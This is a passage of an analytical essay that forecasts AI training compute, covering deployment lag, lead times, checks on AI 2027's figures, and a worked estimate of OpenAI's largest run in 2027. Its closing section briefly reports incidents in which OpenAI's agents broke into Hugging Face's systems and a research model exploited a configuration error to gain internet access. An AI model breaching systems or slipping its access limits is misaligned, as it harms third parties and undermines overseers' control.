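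Applying the paper's depreciation rate to Dean's production figures would leave about 76 million H100e at the end of 2027, compared with his 100 million. The rate is probably too high for this purpose, because the paper bases it on the Titan failure data and on obsolescence, neither of which reliably shows that a chip has left service.

GATE has no deployment lag. It makes rapid growth expensive:

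> total cost = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I × H / Q)^χ − 1]

Here a sets the strength of the effect, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. The paper considers values of χ above 2. If χ = 3 and a = 1, for example, a buyer who adds half as much compute in a year as already exists pays 1.6 times the normal price per unit. A buyer who adds one and a half times as much as already exists pays 3.25 times the normal price per unit. The second purchase is three times as large as the first, but its total cost is about six times as high.

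In GATE, chips start work immediately, however much they cost. The paper attributes these costs partly to the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a chip factory, but the equation treats that delay as an expense, so a planner with enough money never has to wait. This helps to explain why the optimal choice in GATE is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Epoch AI, which built the model, calls dubious. The largest training run also has no lag, because GATE adds compute to it continuously instead of starting a new run on new chips.

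GATE's link from compute to automation draws on Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how AI could automate the economy. Davidson introduced the "FLOP gap", the distance in powers of ten between the effective compute at which AI begins to affect the economy significantly and the amount needed to automate every task. In GATE, the automated share of tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute across this gap. If the gap were four powers of ten, losing 20 percent of compute to deployment lag would lower the automated share by at most 2.4 percentage points. Models of this kind are therefore fairly insensitive to errors in the level of compute, but more sensitive to errors in its growth rate, which compound every year.

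### Lead times that grow with scale

The lead-time essay is about growth rates. Epoch AI uses "lead time" to mean the period from planning a new AI model to deploying it, including any necessary construction. Most of that period comes before the chips are sold, so lead time is separate from the deployment lag.

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
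| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. Epoch AI also argues that because nobody knows what a much larger system will earn, investors prefer to scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold and look at the returns before paying for the next step. Longer lead times delay those returns and so slow growth. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. With lead times included, Epoch AI expects it around 2035.

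The five-year postponement, to 2035, depends on the strong assumption that delays accumulate, in effect because investors wait out each lead time before starting the next tenfold step in spending. Simply adding one year per step would move the date only to about 2032, since a trillion dollars is about 1.8 tenfold steps above $15 billion. Developers can also overlap the steps, for example by applying for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI is unsure of the size of the effect, and one passage of the essay gives eight months per tenfold step, not a year, as the main estimate.

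Spending in 2026 showed no slowdown. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. But OpenAI's plans imply slightly slower growth afterwards. It expects data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, compared with threefold in each of the two years before.

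The essay applies to a developer's whole stock of compute. The largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used a larger share of their compute for them.

### Projecting the largest run directly

In its work on compute thresholds, Epoch AI multiplies the cost of the hardware in the largest run by the computing speed each dollar buys and by the length of the run. This method needs no assumption about how many chips exist or how old they are. The price-performance trend is based on the chips that the largest runs used, which were often a year or more old. The trend therefore already includes the lag between a chip's release and its use in training, as long as developers keep adopting new chips at the same pace.

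The method doesn't limit supply. The median scenario assumes that training compute keeps growing at its past rate of 4.6-fold a year, up to a $200 billion cluster in 2030. The researchers found that the projected runs would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030, and they had to lower their investment figures. A model that starts from chip production would have reached the supply limit earlier in the calculation. The remaining uncertainty about investment is much larger than any hardware correction, since the 2030 cluster costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

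### Testing AI 2027 on the world total

Dean's estimate of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 lies between Epoch AI's estimates of 20 million sold and 16 million running. Dean and Epoch AI count similar chips, since Epoch AI's count for Nvidia also begins with the A100. But Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips and leaves out most early chips from companies other than Nvidia, so comparing sales by year is fairer than comparing totals. Epoch AI says that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that the year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. These figures are enough to work out Epoch AI's column in the table.

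| H100e sold or produced, millions | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 4 | about 1.7 (incomplete) |
| 2024 | 5 | about 4.9 |
| 2025 | 11 | about 13.3 |
| Total | 20 | about 20 |

The totals agree partly by luck. Dean's estimate for 2024 was almost exactly right, and his forecast for 2025 was about 17 percent too low, but his figure for older chips seems too high and offset the shortfall. He counted 2 million H100e from before 2023, which is equivalent to more than six million A100s. Google's chips may account for some of these, but Nvidia had probably sold only about two million A100s in all.

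The forecast of 18 million was slightly below the number of chips sold. It was 12 percent above the number running if deployment lags sales by one quarter, and 50 percent above if the lag is two quarters.

Dean's later totals may prove accurate because his low estimate of sales growth offsets his omission of lag. If cumulative sales grow from 20 million at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI finds for new sales, they will reach 50 million at the end of 2026 and 125 million a year later, both above his forecast. With a lag of one quarter, about 40 million and 99 million would be running on those dates, which nearly matches his figures.

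His projections for individual companies were less accurate.

| H100e added in 2025, millions | Dean's projection | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Meta | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| xAI | 1.3 | 0.4 (running chips) |

For each company, Dean divided expected spending on AI servers by a price per H100e. For xAI, he used the roughly $30 billion the company had announced, which gave 1.3 million H100e. With the 200,000 it already had, xAI would have reached 1.5 million by the end of 2025. The two Colossus sites passed that total between August and November 2026. The xAI forecast was eight to eleven months early because it treated an announced purchase as a working fleet.

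### OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2024

Dean's starting figures for the two leading independent developers were both higher than Epoch AI's later estimates.

| End of 2024, H100e | Dean | Epoch AI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 460,000 | 384,000 | 276,000 to 485,000 |
| Anthropic | 360,000 | 209,000 | 145,000 to 298,000 |

Counting chips too early probably explains little of the OpenAI gap. Dean inferred from OpenAI's costs that it rented an average of about 250,000 H100s during 2024, and assumed the number rose steeply to 460,000 by December. A company pays rent mostly on chips it can use, so his estimate should include few uninstalled ones. How fast the number rose within the year is uncertain. His December figure lies within Epoch AI's interval, and Epoch AI's alternative estimate from spending is higher still, at 506,000. OpenAI was growing so fast that a six-week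 error in the date would also explain the whole gap.

His projection that the leading company would use an average of 1 million H100e in 2025 held up well. If OpenAI's total grew smoothly between Epoch AI's two year-end estimates, it averaged about 0.9 million that year.

Counting chips before they were running could explain all of the Anthropic gap. Dean wrote that much of Anthropic's compute had recently come from an Amazon cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips. At 0.66 H100e each, the chips equal about 262,000 H100e, nearly three quarters of his estimate. The gap would disappear if a little under 60 percent of the cluster was not yet running.

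Spending data support that explanation. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, running 360,000 H100e throughout 2025 would have cost $6.2 billion. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, which would have left only about $0.6 billion to expand its fleet to the estimated 1.19 million H100e it had by the end of the year. Trainium2 chips may have cost less than the assumed price, so some of the cluster could have been running at the start of the year, but probably not most of it.

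### The largest training run

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked the forecasts from its own scenario. It judged compute growth to be "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's, a model OpenAI released in February 2025, but it stressed that this was extremely uncertain because developers reveal so little.

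Dean had projected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026. The calculation behind it is easy to reconstruct:

> 18 million H100e × 9% used by the leading company × 40% of that used for training = about 650,000 H100e

Running that many chips for eight months at 30 percent utilisation gives 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Dean's headline trend assumes 40 percent utilisation, but his detailed budget uses 30 percent because he expected only 20 percent during post-training, the later stage that adapts a model to particular tasks.

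The first two factors were about right. OpenAI had roughly 11 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, if the deployment lag was one quarter. Including that lag would have lowered the projected run by only about 18 percent. If the run fell far short, the main reason must be that OpenAI gave less of its compute to a single model. Even GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reportedly used a cluster of about 250,000 H100e, less than 40 percent of the projected size. The comparison is a little unfair to Dean, because he expected half of the training compute to go to post-training, which doesn't have to run on the same cluster.

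AI Futures Project also expects growth in training compute to slow. If progress continued at the pace it measured for 2025, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and in the number of human researchers moves the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### How lag affects a forecast made in 2026

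In its May 2026 outlook, Epoch AI considers how long the leading developers can keep growing their compute faster than the industry. It cites others' forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which suggests about four times as much compute as a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates growth for the whole industry from spending. The largest cloud companies were increasing their investment by about 70 percent a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two gives 2.2-fold growth a year, and Epoch AI gives a range of two to three.

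If the two companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their combined share grows by a third annually. Starting from 20 percent, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the industry produces chips. To keep quadrupling, investment would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

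The deployment lag changes this date noticeably. OpenAI and Anthropic together had an estimated 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the lag is two quarters, that is 24 percent of the world's running compute, and at the same growth rates they would reach 80 percent in about four years. If the lag is one quarter, their share is 18 percent and they would take about five years. Dividing their running chips by all chips sold would give a starting share of 15 percent and postpone the date by most of another year.

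## One forecast worked through, from chips to effective compute

OpenAI is the easiest leading developer to use as an example because it has disclosed both its power capacity and its planned spending. The aim is to estimate the largest training run it could start at the end of 2027 on the chips it has running by then.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 500,000 H100e for 100 days. Each H100e is rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and utilisation is 35 percent, about what Meta achieved over its whole Llama 3 405B run.

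> 500,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds = 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Most of the work in a real forecast goes into replacing the 500,000.

### The fleet at the end of 2026

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e running at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Blackwells supplied a little over 60 percent of that. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips, so this spending mostly pays for chips already running and needs no correction for deployment lag. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the price that its spending implied at the end of 2025, the sum is

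> $50 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760 hours) = 3.4 million H100e, on average over the year

A fleet that starts the year at 1.74 million and grows steadily has to reach about 5.8 million by December to average 3.4 million. The December figure would be 7.1 million at a price of $1.50 an hour and only 3.7 million at $2.20.

We can check this total against the outside power forecasts that Epoch AI cites, which put OpenAI at 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026. Reaching the midpoint would take 3.6 GW of new capacity, which would probably power mostly GB300s. A GB300 and its share of the network equipment need about 2,220 watts, which gives 1,140 H100e per megawatt. The new chips would therefore add 4.1 million H100e, again bringing the total to about 5.8 million.

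Epoch AI expects roughly fourfold growth in 2026, which would give 7 million. That looks slightly high if the power forecasts are right. OpenAI's compute grew much faster than its power in 2025 because it switched from adding Hoppers to adding Blackwells, but in 2026 it was mostly adding more Blackwells.

Both calculations use figures from the spring, and OpenAI has spent faster since then. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the company's expected cash burn about 80 percent above its earlier forecast. Some of the extra money may have bought more compute, but some may have gone toward higher rents.

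### What OpenAI can add in 2027

OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. A cautious reading is 10 GW of chips delivered, rather than running, by the end of that year. If the fleet has 5.5 GW running at the end of 2026, and the lag between delivery and operation stays at one quarter, the fleet grows about 1.6-fold a year. Under the fixed-lag formula, 89 percent of the delivered chips, or 8.9 GW, are then running at the end of 2027, a gain of 3.4 GW over the year.

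These chips will be delivered between about October 2026 and September 2027. Blackwell went from its first shipments to a majority of Nvidia's sales in two or three quarters. If Rubin does the same, it should account for about half of the new power. Assuming a Rubin needs 3,000 watts including its share of other equipment, about a third more than a GB300, it supplies 1,330 H100e per megawatt, based on its 16-bit rating.

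Some of the rest will come from AMD rather than Nvidia. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI had agreed to rent 457 MW of AMD's MI455X chips for six years. According to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*, the first of this capacity should be available in the first half of 2027 and all of it by early 2028. The table groups AMD's chips with the Blackwells, but there are too few AMD chips for this to matter much.

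The forecast assumes that each chip is retired after four years. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in November that data-centre hardware needs updating every three to five years, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres*. He was arguing that data centres create lasting jobs, so he had a reason to choose a short interval. A four-year life removes only the chips OpenAI was already using at the end of 2023, about 100,000 H100e.

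| Millions of H100e, 16-bit rating | Running, end of 2025 | Added in 2026 | Added in 2027 | Retired | Running, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and older | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Blackwell (and AMD) | 1.1 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Rubin | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Total | 1.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 | −0.1 | 9.9 |

On 8-bit ratings, the same chips would count as 12.6 million H100e, because Rubin's rating improves far more at 8 bits than at 16.

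### Whether OpenAI can pay for it

According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI expects its revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, and its cash burn to fall from $45 billion to $40 billion. Adding revenue to cash burn gives rough total spending of $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. Compute would account for 62 percent of the 2026 total.

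A fleet that averaged 3.4 GW in 2026 and cost $50 billion works out to about $15 billion per gigawatt-year. At that price, the projected fleet would cost about $104 billion in 2027, or 72 percent of total spending. That seems feasible, though a stretch. Lower rents would help, and in early December The Information also reported unsold servers and falling rental rates.

The plan depends far more on revenue. If revenue only doubled and OpenAI burned no more cash than planned, it would have $110 billion to spend. Even if 72 percent of that went on compute, it would pay for an average of only about 5.4 GW, slightly less than OpenAI should already have at the end of 2026. The fleet would then hardly grow in 2027 unless investors or lenders covered the difference. Dina also reports that OpenAI was struggling to close a reduced funding round of $20 billion and that the lack of a credit rating makes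 borrowing expensive. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation to investors raised OpenAI's planned long-term compute spending by more than 40 percent from February's target.

Local opposition could also slow construction. In November, several states elected governors who had promised tighter rules on data centres, and the governor-elect of Texas called for an immediate moratorium. Lehane said some OpenAI projects might be delayed (The Business Times, *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*), but the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said it would press ahead (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*). Very large sites take two to three years to build, so most of those due to open in 2027 should already be under construction. New restrictions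 would probably affect forecasts for 2028 and 2029 more than those for 2027.

### How much of the fleet one run can use

OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, roughly half of its compute bill. Half of its fleet at the end of the year was about 900,000 H100e. If 2025 was like 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments, not to the final training of new models.

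Other developers also seem to devote a lot of compute to research. Epoch AI says most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went on research and training. It also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepMind's training used about 40 percent of Google's compute. None of these figures shows how much went to a single model.

The size of known clusters is better evidence for that:

- **Meta.** In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training leading models, about 15 percent of its AI compute. Its largest disclosed run used only 32,000 chips, or about 6 percent of the fleet it had running at the end of that year.
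- **OpenAI.** The cluster reported for GPT-6 Astra supplied about 250,000 H100e. That is 14 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, or about 11 percent of the fleet it probably had by March 2026, when training may have been under way.

A central value of 12 percent fits the Astra case. Experiments could still take most of the research budget, because the final run does not last all year. A run that used 12 percent of a constant fleet for 100 days would use about 3 percent of the year's compute, or about 7 percent of the half that goes to research.

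The share could be lower in 2027, because OpenAI expects revenue to triple while the fleet in this forecast grows only 1.7-fold. If revenue per H100e serving users stayed the same, serving them would take nearly 90 percent of the fleet, up from half. More efficient models and higher prices should prevent most of that increase, but probably not all of it. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own chips, which could add up to about a quarter to OpenAI's total. The fleet estimate excludes those chips, and OpenAI probably can't switch them to training.

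There is also pressure to increase the share, because Epoch AI expected larger shares to keep training runs growing quickly for a while. A quarter of the fleet is a reasonable upper estimate, since a run that size would use half of all research compute while it lasted.

### Physical compute

Twelve percent of 9.9 million is 1.19 million H100e, equal to about 475,000 GB200s. With the same utilisation and run length as in the simple case,

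> 1.19 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds = 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is nearly a hundred times the compute of Llama 3 405B and slightly less than the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Dean had projected for a run ending by early 2026.

The run would probably use Blackwells, because they make up most of the fleet and the first leading model trained on Rubin may not appear before late 2027 or mid-2028. Finding enough of them in one place could be hard. The Abilene site would hold roughly a million H100e if all of its planned 1.2 GW went to running and cooling Blackwells, so the run would fill the whole site or have to be split between sites.

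A hundred days is a round number, and OpenAI could train for longer, up to the economic limit of about nine months.

The forecast implies that training compute will grow more slowly than in the past. If Astra trained for 100 days at the same utilisation, its run used about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The projected run would be nearly five times as large and start about 1.8 years later, a growth rate of 2.4-fold a year. To match the 4.6-fold annual growth of earlier years, OpenAI would have to give the run almost 40 percent of its fleet or train for most of a year.

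### Estimates of software efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency triples every year, with an interval of 2-fold to 6-fold. If it triples each year, software efficiency at the end of 2027 will be 3², or 9, times its level at the end of 2025.

> effective compute = 3.6 × 10²⁷ × 9 = 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

If software efficiency grows 6-fold a year, the multiplier after two years is 36, four times as large.

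Estimates have also changed. Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 model of the best run length used a rate equivalent to 1.7-fold a year, which gives a multiplier of only 3 over two years.

A common way to estimate the rate is to collect many published models and fit a line that predicts performance from training compute and date. The yearly gain is then

> yearly gain = 10^(points gained per year at fixed compute ÷ points gained per tenfold increase in compute)

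Suppose models improve by 2.4 points a year on some test when compute stays the same. The estimated gain depends on how much more compute would have helped:

| Points per tenfold increase in compute (illustration) | Yearly gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2-fold |
| 5 | 3-fold |
| 3.1 | 6-fold |

A moderate disagreement about the value of compute therefore becomes a large disagreement about software. It is hard to settle with published models, because the newest ones usually have both the most compute and the best methods, and there are few cases in which only one of the two changed.

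Experiments avoid this problem. Researchers can train one model with old methods and another with new ones, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. But they can rarely afford to do this at the scale of a leading model. Small experiments will underestimate the value of a method that saves more compute in large runs than in small ones, and overestimate the value of one that helps only small models.

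Forecasters can also compare models released at different times that reach the same score on a test. This captures improvements in training data and in the later stages of training, which a fit to how well models predict text can miss. But it can give too high a figure if the newer model trained on material resembling the test, or on answers written by a larger model. In the latter case, the developer has moved some of the compute out of the final run, so counting only that run makes the method look more efficient than it is.

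These methods measure somewhat different things, so they would give different rates even with perfect measurements. A forecast of the final run alone should use a rate that includes gains from better data and later training stages. A forecast of a developer's whole compute budget should also count the compute used to produce that data.

### Counting low-precision arithmetic twice

It is easy to count the gain from training with 8-bit numbers twice, once as a hardware improvement, because chips do more operations per second, and once as a software improvement, because engineers had to work out how to do it without harming the model.

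Suppose switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training makes it 1.33 times as fast, as in Nvidia's test on a GB200. A run that took 100 days now takes 75, with the same number of operations and an equally good model. Software efficiency has improved 1.33-fold when measured in chip-hours or dollars, but has not changed when measured in FLOP.

| How the forecaster counts the change | Hardware factor | Software factor | Total gain |
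|---|---|---|---|
| Measured speed, software measured in FLOP | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 16-bit speed, software measured in chip-hours | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Measured speed, software measured in chip-hours | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.77 |
| 8-bit rating, software measured in chip-hours | 2 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

The first two rows are correct, the third is too high by one third, and the fourth is twice the true gain. The fourth row also assumes that utilisation stays the same when the rated speed doubles, but utilisation fell by about a third in Nvidia's test.

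A forecaster can make the same mistake with utilisation. Better software raised utilisation sharply on H100s during 2024, and an estimate of software progress measured in chip-hours would already include that gain. A forecaster who uses such an estimate should therefore keep utilisation at its old level.

Epoch AI's 3-fold estimate is based on its database of models, which records training compute in FLOP. The estimate should therefore include little of the gain from faster number formats, so the forecast can combine it with a higher speed for 8-bit training. Forecasts based on the falling cost of a given level of performance need more care to avoid double counting, because that cost already reflects cheaper chips, faster formats and better methods.

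### Changing one input at a time

The central forecast is 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute. Each row in the next table changes one input and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input (central value) | Low case | Effective compute, 10²⁸ FLOP | High case | Effective compute, 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment lag (one quarter) | Two quarters | 2.9 | None | 3.7 |
| Retirement (four-year life) | 30 percent lost in 2027 | 2.6 | None | 3.3 |
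| Number format (16-bit) | – | – | 4-bit | 5.1 |
| Growth in 2027 (10 GW delivered) | None | 1.9 | 12 GW delivered | 3.8 |
| Utilisation (35 percent) | 25 percent | 2.3 | 45 percent | 4.2 |
| Run length (100 days) | 60 days | 1.9 | 180 days | 5.8 |
| Share of fleet in the run (12 percent) | 5 percent | 1.3 | 25 percent | 6.7 |
| Software efficiency (3-fold a year) | 2-fold | 1.4 | 6-fold | 13 |

Lag has a small effect partly because it applies only to the chips added in 2027. A forecast that started from chip sales would have to apply the lag to the whole fleet.

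The low case for retirement applies one year of *GATE*'s loss rate, which is probably too high. A fixed life of three years would lower the result by only about 3 percent. If OpenAI filled the freed power capacity with new chips, its total would rise slightly, because new chips do more per watt.

The number-format row uses measured speed-ups. Training in 8 bits would give 4.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Mistakenly combining 8-bit ratings with 35 percent utilisation would give about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

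If the inputs vary independently and the cases are treated as roughly 90 percent ranges, the combined uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction. Knowing the lag and the retirement rate exactly would narrow that by only about 1 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from software efficiency and the share of the fleet.

### Capacity that developers leave unused

The forecast is for a run that OpenAI could make but may choose not to. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The decision followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

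OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, after tightening its security and blocking internet access (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

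An 11-day pause would reduce a 100-day run's compute by 11 percent if the finishing date were fixed. If OpenAI finished later instead, the run would lose no compute, and some of the chips could do other work during the pause. Short pauses therefore affect when a model is finished more than its size. A lasting change in how OpenAI uses its chips would matter more. Axios reports that the company is giving more compute to studying how its models reason and act, which leaves less for other work, possibly including the largest run.
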